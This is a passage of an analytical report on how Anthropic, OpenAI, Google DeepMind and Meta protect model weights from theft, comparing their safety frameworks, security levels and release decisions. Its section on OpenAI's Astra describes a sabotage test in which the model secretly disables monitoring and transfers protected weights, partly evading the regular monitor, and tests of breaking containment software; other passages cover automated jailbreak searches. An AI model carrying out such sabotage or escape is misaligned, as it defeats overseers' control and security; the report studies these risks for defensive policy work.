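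The report adds some detail about the weight security controls that Anthropic described in 2025. Only approved company devices can log in to systems containing the weights, users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and technical rules block copying to storage outside the protected area. Stolen credentials should fail if someone uses them from an unapproved network. These measures make a hacker's work harder, but ASL-3 still does not cover attacks by a state that targets Anthropic. The company says stopping such an attacker would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

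Anthropic concluded that it met the industry recommendation for non-novel weapons, though it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold for these weapons. For novel weapons, it called the risk low because Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, so it claimed no credit for its safeguards. It noted that removing some training data had weakened the model's dangerous abilities, and that a sophisticated actor with the weights might plausibly undo this by fine-tuning. The data-filtering experiments described above suggest the same, at least for an actor with access to the right documents.

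Anthropic discovered after February that one of its safeguards, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, had not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's disclosure of this in its next risk report, from August 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each.

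These users did not have the weights, and outside vendors had done some vetting. Refusal training presumably still applied. But Anthropic had judged its safeguards sufficient in February, while the gap was open. If Anthropic can be wrong about where its classifiers run, it could also be wrong about who can reach its weights, which is harder for it to test and for outsiders to see.

The policy provides only limited outside checks on such judgements. It requires external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has also been able to request a review. A separate annual review checks whether the company follows its procedures, but not how secure the weights are.

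*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, points out that offensive hacking has no chapter, rating or threshold of its own in the August report. Yet hacking drove more changes in the report than anything else, including in the appendix on weight security. Without a threshold for hacking, neither column of the policy specifies how well a developer should guard the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities, such as Mythos Preview. A thief could use those abilities immediately, without the laboratory or materials that a biological weapon requires.

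### The novel-weapons threshold and Mythos 5

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed the definition of the novel-weapons threshold in Version 3.3. It said the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about.

| | February 2026 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
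| What the model does | Significantly helps the team | Stands in for scarce expertise, so that the team no longer needs one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Compared with | Nothing specified | What the team could do with the best AI models of 2023 |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new threshold requires the model to do much more, because the team must be able to complete the whole project, from designing the agent to releasing it. A model that makes an existing team of specialists twice as fast might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. The new threshold is easier to cross in another respect, because the weapon can be less destructive than before.

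There is a good argument for a narrower definition, because "significantly helps" could describe any capable research assistant. In the tests reported in February, experts called Opus 4.6 a useful force multiplier for the speed and breadth of research, but it did not consistently produce new biological insights. In another trial, experts used the model to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, and their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had set 1.8 or more as enough to rule out the dangerous ability. A definition based on whether a model can replace a specialist is easier to connect to such tests.

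In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the new definition a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. A team might get a new weapon in another way, for instance by trying many more designs with its existing specialists.

The case of Mythos 5 shows how much the wording matters. On 9 June 2026, two weeks after the change, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It still judged that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold.

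The two judgements are compatible under the new definition, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. They would have been harder to reconcile under the old definition, which required only significant help to a moderately resourced team with experts. Even then, they would have conflicted only if that help extended to weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The timing is awkward, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic changed the definition in order to release the model.

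Crossing the threshold would have had little direct effect on weight security. Anthropic's own plan would have required ASL-3-strength safeguards for more kinds of use, but no stronger protection against theft. The main difference is that Anthropic would have had to discuss publicly whether it met a recommendation of roughly SL4, after saying in February that it had not achieved defence against state attackers.

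Excluding state attackers is much harder to defend for a model like Mythos 5 than it was for Opus 4, where the main concern was that the model might help undergraduates. For novel weapons, the February report focuses instead on moderately well-resourced programmes, and cites evidence that some exist in secret despite international bans. A government running such a programme could both steal the model's weights and misuse the model.

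If a model can significantly help that government, the security standard does not cover one of the most important actors to stop. Suppose j is 0.02, H is 1, and such a state has a 30 per cent chance of stealing the weights. The risk is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 = 0.314, and theft accounts for more than 95 per cent of it. Perfect classifiers would lower the risk only to 0.3. The 30 per cent figure is invented, but Anthropic does not claim in its description of ASL-3 that the true number is lower.

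The danger may be smaller than this, because the state has to know that the model would help, decide to steal it, and then succeed in making and using a weapon. Anthropic considers this sequence highly unlikely. According to ai.rud.is, the August assessment still rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. But a lack of capability is no longer enough to justify that rating. If safeguards are part of the justification, the rating also depends on how likely the state is to steal the weights.

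### Progress on the safety roadmap

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) sets goals that it tracks publicly but does not treat as hard commitments. The main security goal is to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements to its internal systems by 1 July 2027. Anthropic describes this as major hardening rather than a particular RAND level. It redacts parts of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which is understandable but makes progress hard for outsiders to judge.

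In October 2026, the company added data centre security to this goal because it is building more of its own facilities. Its own facilities could partly answer Oliver Habryka's objection that staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft have physical access to machines running Claude, since Anthropic would control who enters them. But every copy of the weights still held by a cloud company needs protection, and Anthropic also has to learn to guard data centres, which others used to do for it.

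The roadmap includes "moonshot" research for a time when the world's best-resourced attackers might target Anthropic. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists seven candidate projects from February, including tests of confidential computing throughout a model's development and a system that would let even researchers use models without access to the raw weights. The company chose two projects in April.

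One was a small-scale trial of research under extreme security, with isolated networks and limited remote connections. Anthropic planned to finish an inventory and a cost estimate by 15 May, then moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary improvements. It also said in May that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

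By October Anthropic was somewhat more positive. It had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows down work, and had begun using some of the necessary controls. It planned to run models for users in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on the corresponding physical security, which SL5 would also require.

In the other project, Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also began signing all internal traffic to and from its models, which has caught one harmless fault. The main purpose is to detect tampering with a model rather than theft. A check like this might also expose weights hidden in a model's answers, as described in the previous section, but only if it verified the random choices between tokens as well as the weights.

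Anthropic built an automated system to search for jailbreaks of the biological classifiers it uses as deployment safeguards, and compared it with outside testers competing for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It took one or two days instead of weeks or months. Anthropic can use the system to find and repair weaknesses faster, but it doesn't help against someone who has stolen the weights. The company has published no comparable test of its weight security.

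### Can a company reach SL4 or SL5?

SL4 and SL5 pose different problems, and Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks apply mainly to SL5. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes confidential computing, and the candidate project on that technology would have addressed SL4 most directly. Anthropic did not select the project, though it may be pursuing the technology elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that developers can run advanced models on separate networks. According to the February report, Claude Gov, a version for national security work, runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds for users with security clearances. The best version at that time was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows that isolation can work for a limited number of vetted users, but not that Anthropic could train new models that way or serve millions of customers. Isolation also weakens the other safeguards, since Anthropic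 does not currently monitor how people use Claude Gov.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Anthropic first defined ASL-3 in September 2023 and activated it 20 months later, in May 2025. It now thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, about a year after Version 3.0. Its main security improvements are due in July 2027, so a model could cross the automated-research threshold before they are finished. Anthropic does not claim that even the finished improvements will amount to SL4.

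The cost of extreme security is hard to estimate. Anthropic planned to analyse the costs and timing, but its October update gives no figures. Slower research could matter more to a leading developer than the price of equipment. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival, and new security measures slow its research by 20 per cent. If the rival continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by about 2.4 months each year and disappears after two and a half years. With a 5 per cent slowdown, the lead would last ten years. Until a developer publishes measurements, outsiders cannot tell which case is more realistic.

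Governments could reduce some of these costs by sharing intelligence about planned attacks, vetting staff and inspecting hardware. They could also require every leading developer to meet the same standard, which would weaken the competitive argument against slowing down. RAND expects SL5 to need national security help, which implies a close relationship between the company and its government. That government would then have more influence over the model, and perhaps more access to it, which some employees and foreign customers might not welcome.

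The SL5 Task Force's draft standard gives developers something more specific to plan around. It focuses on models for internal research, which avoids much of the conflict between isolating a model and selling it. That focus fits Anthropic's automated-research threshold better than it fits Mythos 5. A model that a company sells has to run where customers can reach it, and the production copy needs protection from the same attackers as the stored copy.

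## OpenAI's High and Critical standards and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached Critical, the higher of the two capability levels in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls strict enough for that level. OpenAI has described some of the controls it used for Astra, but its announcements about the model do not include a security standard for Critical models.

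### Security during development, safeguards before release

OpenAI published this second version of the framework on 15 April 2025. It concerns harms as large as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches High in one of three areas if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. It reaches Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

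| Area | High | What OpenAI requires at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps novices create known threats | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external deployment | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
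| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable engineering assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

At High, OpenAI requires security controls while it develops the model, but requires misuse safeguards only before it offers the model to outsiders. Anthropic's 2025 policy likewise required security before deployment safeguards, because a thief can take a model before its release. For self-improvement, OpenAI's framework requires no misuse safeguards at High. An ordinary customer could probably do little harm with an engineering assistant, but a rival developer might want to steal one.

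OpenAI considers the two requirements together when it decides whether to release a model. Its staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and matches each one to safeguards and security controls. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Weak security could therefore, in principle, count against a release.

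OpenAI can make three kinds of claim about malicious users in this report: that they won't be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Stolen weights undermine all three, although the first would partly hold if OpenAI had filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

### The High security standard

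OpenAI sets out the High security standard in an appendix of about two pages. Employees should have only the access their jobs require, and must log in with multi-factor authentication on approved devices. The company has to encrypt data, divide its networks into separate parts, keep security staff on call around the clock and bring in outside auditors. More than one person has to approve changes to critical infrastructure. But access to the models only "may require additional approvals", whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and RAND's SL3 include approval by a second person.

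The appendix does not name a RAND level. It describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from a hobbyist to an intelligence agency. OpenAI commits to keeping detailed threat models, but the framework does not include them. The appendix does not mention model weights, and the rest of the framework mentions them only where OpenAI discusses releasing them.

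OpenAI aligns its practices with general standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security management internationally, and FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services. Such certificates are useful because an outsider has checked the company's procedures, but they do not establish which of RAND's attacker classes the company could stop.

On paper, OpenAI's standard covers more insiders than Anthropic's, which excludes employees with access to the most sensitive systems. But it is much harder to tell whether OpenAI meets its standard, because OpenAI has not named a kind of attacker that its security must stop. Anthropic had promised to stop corporate espionage teams, so Oliver Habryka could argue that it was probably in breach.

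### Releasing the weights and losing them

OpenAI has to reassess a model before publishing its weights if the earlier reports on its capabilities and safeguards would no longer reasonably apply after publication. The same rule applies if the company starts letting customers fine-tune the model. Evaluators should match their tests to the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. OpenAI's researchers did this in the worst-case study of gpt-oss.

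In its framework, OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only for models it intends to release. It has no equivalent rule for theft, although stolen weights give people the same access as released ones. Anthropic, by contrast, told evaluators in its 2025 policy to allow for theft.

OpenAI's tests still account for part of the advantage a thief would have, because evaluators use a version of the model that rarely refuses. The company treats their results as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also promises to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working as expected, and a confirmed theft would surely count as such evidence.

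### Allowing for other developers' models

The framework's marginal-risk clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer produces a High or Critical model without comparable protection. Anthropic reasons in a similar way about its competitors. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has produced such a model. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

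The condition about overall risk matters most. Suppose a misuse actor has a 50 per cent chance of getting the necessary help from a rival's model and, independently, a 2 per cent chance of getting it from OpenAI's, which makes the chance of getting it from at least one 51 per cent. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until the chance for its model was 45 per cent, it would still be more protective than the rival, but the combined chance would rise to 72.5 per cent. If the chance for the rival's model were 95 per cent, the same change would add only about two percentage points to the combined chance.

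It is unclear whether OpenAI could also use the clause to relax weight security, because the framework sometimes includes security controls among the safeguards and sometimes lists them separately. Relaxing security would be harder to undo, since a company can't recall stolen weights. OpenAI does not invoke the clause in its published case for releasing Astra.

### The halt rule and Astra

In all three areas, OpenAI's instruction for Critical models was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not write that standard in April 2025. It said it had no Critical models then and expected to update the framework before it had one.

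Sixteen months later, it had to apply the rule to Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and paused work on the model that did not meet stricter controls |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity |
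| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI published its first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it reached its conclusion about the model. The stricter controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access, more monitoring, and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". A thief who copies an encrypted file can't use it without the key. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption protects stored copies better than copies in use. OpenAI did not describe how it protects the keys or the copies in use.

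According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI afterward paused some frontier training, including some for Astra, for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Some larger training runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold for longer, and OpenAI restarted the largest once new safety and security requirements were in place.

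OpenAI therefore never halted all work on Astra, but it can argue that it followed its rule. It did not conclude that the model was Critical until about 1 September, and by then it had the new requirements. The rule also requires OpenAI only to specify a standard, not to publish it or have an outsider approve it. If the August requirements were the Critical standard, work that met them could continue.

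This reading gives OpenAI a lot of freedom, because the company decides when a model counts as Critical. It applies the lower threshold as a precaution. For example, it treats Astra as High in biology, although further laboratory studies might show that the model is less dangerous. If OpenAI had taken the same approach to Critical, its finding of 7 August would have been enough to trigger the halt. The framework separately calls for extra protection during the development of models that OpenAI expects to become Critical, and the August controls look like an attempt to provide it.

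OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, does not contain a Critical security standard, and neither do the two earlier announcements. All three use the April 2025 definition of Critical in cybersecurity, and none mentions a revised framework. OpenAI may be keeping a written standard private to avoid helping attackers, but it could name the class of attacker the standard should stop without revealing how the defences work, as RAND does for its levels.

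### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI gives more detail about protecting weights in the security chapter of a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI encrypts "unreleased" weights in storage and in transit, and lists logging and approval by more than one person among its access controls. "Unreleased" presumably means that OpenAI has not published the weights, so the measures should cover Astra.

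OpenAI allows only authorised staff to use the internal interfaces to the model's parameters, and limits how quickly they can make requests. It also screens employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in restricted environments that block most outgoing connections by default. Several of these measures appear in RAND's SL3 benchmark, but OpenAI does not claim to meet SL3, and its short list does not show how widely it applies each measure.

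OpenAI gives insiders their own entry in the list but does not distinguish among outside attackers, so it is unclear whether its measures should stop a criminal group, a state, or neither.

The policy divides cyber capabilities into three tiers, and the top tier has the same definition as Critical. But the security chapter has a single list of measures for all frontier models, so it does not show what OpenAI added when Astra reached the top tier. The policy also has no halt rule. If the remaining risk is too high, it requires OpenAI to add further measures before deployment.

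The policy is broader than the Preparedness Framework in one respect. It covers risks from storing a model as well as from using it, and applies to incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A stolen model could meet that threshold well before it caused harm on the scale the Preparedness Framework addresses.

### Theft in the case for releasing Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI named two pathways by which Astra could cause severe cyber harm. Malicious people could use the model to attack well-defended systems, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The company did not list theft as a third pathway. The system card, released two days later, lists the same two pathways.

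The system card does cover weight security elsewhere. OpenAI reports that it encrypted Astra's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and tightened access to them. A two-paragraph security section mentions limits on outgoing data, an insider-risk programme, and "dedicated detections and controls to mitigate model-weight exfiltration". OpenAI also says that its public account of the safeguards summarises a fuller internal report and omits details that could help attackers. The internal report may contain a proper assessment of theft.

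The published evidence is nevertheless much stronger on jailbreaks than on theft. Tested without its classifiers, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prompts designed to draw out harmful cyber assistance, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. Attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, which partly explains Sol's low score. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra did not refuse those simply because it had learned to recognise that attacker's methods.

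Four private companies also tested Astra with its safeguards in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, and it added protections against them. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI published no test results or estimate of the remaining risk for weight security.

This gap makes it hard to know how much the better safeguards are worth. In the formula from the first section, suppose the better safeguards reduced j, the chance that they fail against someone using the product, from 0.05 to 0.01. The benefit depends on s, the chance that the misuse actor gets the weights. The table again sets H, the harm, to 1.

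| s | Risk when j is 0.05 | Risk when j is 0.01 | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0595 | 0.0199 | 67 per cent |
| 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.0595 | 39 per cent |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.208 | 13 per cent |

These numbers are invented, and outsiders can't tell which row is closest to Astra's case.

### When the misuse actor is a hacker

At the High standard in biology, the main potential misuser is a novice, who would probably need someone else to steal the weights and pass them on. At the Critical standard in cybersecurity, the people most able to misuse the model may also be able to steal it. OpenAI's threat model includes both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations. Its worst cases include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. A group with the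 skill to attempt any of these could also try to break into OpenAI.

Suppose a skilled hacking group has a 10 per cent chance of stealing Astra's weights. For that group, s is 0.1. For a particular novice, s also depends on the chance that the stolen weights reach that person. If that chance is 5 per cent, the novice's s is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, one-twentieth of the group's value.

Astra's safeguards hold back much of its cyber ability. OpenAI tested how often the model would write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw can be used in an attack. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of these tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, a programme with fewer restrictions for vetted customers who defend computer systems. Even in Daybreak Blue, it fully answered only 3.5 per cent of the requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. Someone who stole the model's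 weights and trained away the refusals could escape both sets of limits.

However, the most skilled thieves might gain the least from the model, because a leading intelligence agency already has specialists and a stock of unpublished exploits. Astra's ability to overcome the best defences is also in some doubt. In tests that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack a fully hardened target.

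In OpenAI's own tests, Astra did better. It took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, Astra also found a way to take full control of a well-defended operating system. Experts supervised these tests for safety but gave the model no ideas. A group that could already do such work might still want a model that does it in a day or two, because the group could then attack many more targets at once.

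Such a group might also take over a vetted customer's account instead of stealing the weights, though OpenAI could still cut off the account's access. OpenAI includes account takeover in its threat model and requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on extra account security.

### Astra as a possible thief

OpenAI's second pathway, unauthorised actions by the model, includes one form of theft, in which a model working inside the company as a programmer could copy weights itself. In a test of secret sabotage, OpenAI gave Astra an ordinary coding task and told it to carry out a hidden one at the same time. The hidden tasks included disabling monitoring and transferring protected weights. The test ran on isolated imitations of the company's internal services.

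A monitor built for the test, with access to both Astra's reasoning and its actions, caught nearly all of the successful sabotage. OpenAI's regular monitoring system did less well, and Astra sometimes completed the hidden task without triggering the top-priority alert that calls in the security team. OpenAI does not report results for weight transfers separately, so it is unclear whether they were easier or harder to detect than other sabotage.

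Astra was following instructions in this test, so the results are evidence of what it can do, not of how it would act without those instructions. In most of OpenAI's other tests, it stayed within limits more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a dishonest employee, or a hacker using an employee's account, could give the model similar instructions, and if it followed them, it could help the thief get past controls designed for humans.

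OpenAI also tested whether Astra could break the kinds of software the company uses to contain models. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, and Sol against one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on this software alone, because further barriers, including hardened virtual machines, surround it. The test did not measure whether Astra could get through all the barriers in sequence.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had already listed the company's own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical cyber model. For a model like this, j and s are connected, although the formula treats them as separate. Someone who jailbreaks Astra could use it to look for a way into OpenAI's servers. If the attempt succeeded, the attacker would keep a copy of the weights even if OpenAI fixed the jailbreak the next day.

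## Security targets at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind ties its security recommendations to RAND's scale. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each of its main capability thresholds. Google DeepMind published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026 and still listed it as the latest in late July. Meta and xAI also have policies for protecting weights, but neither uses RAND's levels.

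### Google's two kinds of protection

Google divides its protections into security mitigations, which should stop people from stealing or altering the weights, and deployment mitigations, which should stop people from misusing a model Google has released. Deployment mitigations include refusal training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification. Google says security matters because anyone who gets the weights may be able to remove safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model".

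If a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google wants its weights secured before further development but requires deployment mitigations only before an external release. OpenAI also calls for weight security first and deployment mitigations later.

Google also assesses deployment safeguards and security differently. Its staff test the deployment safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. If the model has reached a "critical capability level", Google's name for its main thresholds, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before release. For security, Google says only that it subjects its infrastructure to penetration tests and other assessments.

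Google's definition of misuse includes the use of stolen models. But Google does not list theft among the factors for judging the remaining risk, unless theft is covered by one of them, the chance that someone circumvents or deactivates the safeguards. A safety case could therefore credit the safeguards in full without estimating s, the chance that the misuse actor gets the weights.

### The level for each threshold

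| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause severe additional harm | SL2+ | Theft could be very damaging, but the people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional harm | SL2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation could limit the harm |
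| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Accelerated AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 | A thief could use the model to build stronger ones, but the weights are only part of what speeds up research |
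| Automated AI research | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities |

SL2+ is Google's addition to RAND's scale. It supplements SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, round-the-clock incident response, and tests in which staff imitate advanced hacking groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the change as a higher security bar for misuse risks.

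The added measures are aimed at much the same attackers as RAND's SL3, but they lack an important control against "unilateral access", in which one person can reach the weights alone. Google lists measures to prevent this only at SL3, while Anthropic's ASL-3 protections already include approval by a second person. For a model that could help with weapons, Google would rely more on screening and watching its employees than on preventing any one of them from acting alone.

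Google also says it follows the goals of RAND's levels, not the specific measures in RAND's benchmarks. This is a fair use of the scale, since RAND never intended the benchmarks as a compliance standard, but it means outsiders can't use them as a checklist of what Google has done.

In its reasoning about weapons, Google rightly asks whether the people a model would help could also steal it, and concludes that they are unlikely to pose a threat on the level of RAND's OC3 groups. That is reasonable for direct theft, but a small group could also get the weights from a more capable thief. In the Astra example above, a novice had a 0.5 per cent chance of getting them this way, which could easily exceed a small group's chance of stealing them directly. Google mentions that a leak could be very damaging, but doesn't explain how this affected its choice of SL2+.

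The argument about hacking depends on how quickly defenders react. They can use AI to find and fix flaws, but many organisations are slow to install patches, and someone who steals the model can start attacking at once. Google doesn't estimate how long this dangerous period would last. It also accepts that states might want such a model, and RAND does not expect SL2 or even SL3 to stop a state that seriously tries to steal one.

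### Why AI research gets a higher level

A stolen model that can do AI research could add more kinds of danger than one that helps with biological weapons, because the thief could use it to build further models, including ones that cross the thresholds for weapons and hacking. Google thinks the effects on society's ability to govern AI could be long-lasting, and that the result could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence against rapidly improving systems.

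The likely thief is also different. Using an automated researcher takes a great deal of computing power, which suggests a state or a rival developer. These are among the most capable thieves, so Google can't argue, as it does for weapons, that the people who would benefit most are unlikely to get the weights. Both s and H in the formula from the first section are higher.

Google recommends only SL3 for accelerated research because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into a company's tools and working methods. Someone who stole only the weights would have to rebuild those tools and methods. Once a model can replace whole research teams, more of the value is in the weights, and Google accepts that "exceptional security" is justified despite the harm to innovation. Even then, like Anthropic, it recommends only SL4, which is not meant to stop the top-priority operations of the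 most capable states.

The threshold for accelerated research also comes late, because a model reaches it only after someone has used it to speed up AI progress substantially. The model would be worth stealing before then. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels to give itself time to prepare, but doesn't attach a security level to them.

### What happens if other developers don't follow

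Google presents the levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and says its own security may often exceed them. It also says the recommendations would be "of limited social utility" if only some developers followed them. For SL4, it says the whole field must take on the burden.

Google's rules for accepting risk allow it to proceed without the recommended level of security. It can do so if it judges its existing security adequate, for instance because that security matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. For an external release, it would still have to judge the risk remaining after deployment mitigations acceptable.

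The calculation for OpenAI's marginal-risk clause showed that matching a careless competitor can add a lot of risk. As written, that clause is stricter than Google's framework because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the competitor and to acknowledge the change publicly. Google's framework requires neither.

Google faces the same collective action problem that Anthropic describes. But if every developer may settle for matching the others' security, none has to be the first to reach SL3 or SL4.

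### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cyber alert

According to Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the framework's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and the company's mitigations remained active. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published documents, summarises these claims in its record *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

Google could therefore justify the release by the model's limited ability, without relying on safeguard credit. Under Version 3.1, it treats the risk from a model below every threshold as acceptable and requires a safety case only at a critical level. The recommended security levels also apply only once a model reaches a critical level, so a model that has reached at most an alert threshold has no SL2+ target. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies security mitigations before models reach critical levels, but it doesn't state a security level that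 readers could check them against.

A reader could find out little more about Google's security if a Gemini model crossed the threshold. Google does not promise to publish its penetration tests, or to reveal whether it met SL2+ or accepted something else as adequate. It aims to inform government authorities if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, but this would help the authorities more than the public.

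Critics have complained about Google's transparency before. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics said broke promises made to the American government and at an international summit. For a later model, Google DeepMind published a separate report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). But a reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter objected that Google had not named the outside institutions that tested the model, so nobody could ask them to confirm its account. This problem would be worse for weight security, where much of the evidence has to stay secret and it matters more who the auditor is.

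### Meta: safeguards for weights it may publish

Meta publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed, so it has to judge the same safeguards under very different conditions. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated on 7 April 2026, Meta rates each model's risk before safeguards as moderate or lower, high, or critical. It rates a model high if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe involving chemical or biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. Meta's 2025 policy for such a model was "Do not release", but it may now release one if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

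Meta requires stricter access controls for the weights of high and critical models. It promises to prevent theft of critical models only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but does not apply this qualification to high models. It names no RAND level and describes attackers only as "internal and external threat actors". Meta promises to include an overview of its weight security in the report on each model, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the subject. However, readers can't compare the overview with a target because Meta doesn't specify which attackers it aims to stop.

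Meta is clearer about how publishing a model's weights changes the value of its safeguards. If Meta keeps a model closed, it tests the safeguards against people who use jailbreaks through the product, and takes into account the security protecting the weights. If it may publish the weights, it also assumes that attackers can retrain the model. Its staff therefore train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

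This rule should make it very hard to publish a high-risk model. Meta's example of an acceptable result on a biological weapons test is at least 80 per cent safe answers to ordinary requests and 40 per cent under a typical set of attacks. The second figure is lenient, since a model could meet it while responding unsafely to 60 per cent of the attacks. But researchers have reduced refusals on open models to a few per cent by altering the weights. If Meta counts such alterations among the attacks, a model protected only by refusal training would probably fail even this test, and would have to be safe enough without that training.

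The framework is less clear about theft from a closed model. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta defines critical risk partly as a danger that exists before full release, including if someone steals the weights. Read literally, this would make almost any high-risk model critical, because a thief would get the model's dangerous abilities. Meta presumably also considers how likely theft is, but it doesn't explain how.

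### Meta's open and closed models in 2026

| Model | Released or announced | Weights | What Meta said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed | Safeguards reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for release in the Meta AI product |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | August | Open | Chemical and biological risk is moderate or lower |
| Muse Wonder | Shortly before Muse Spark Open | Closed | Meta generally does not open its most advanced models |
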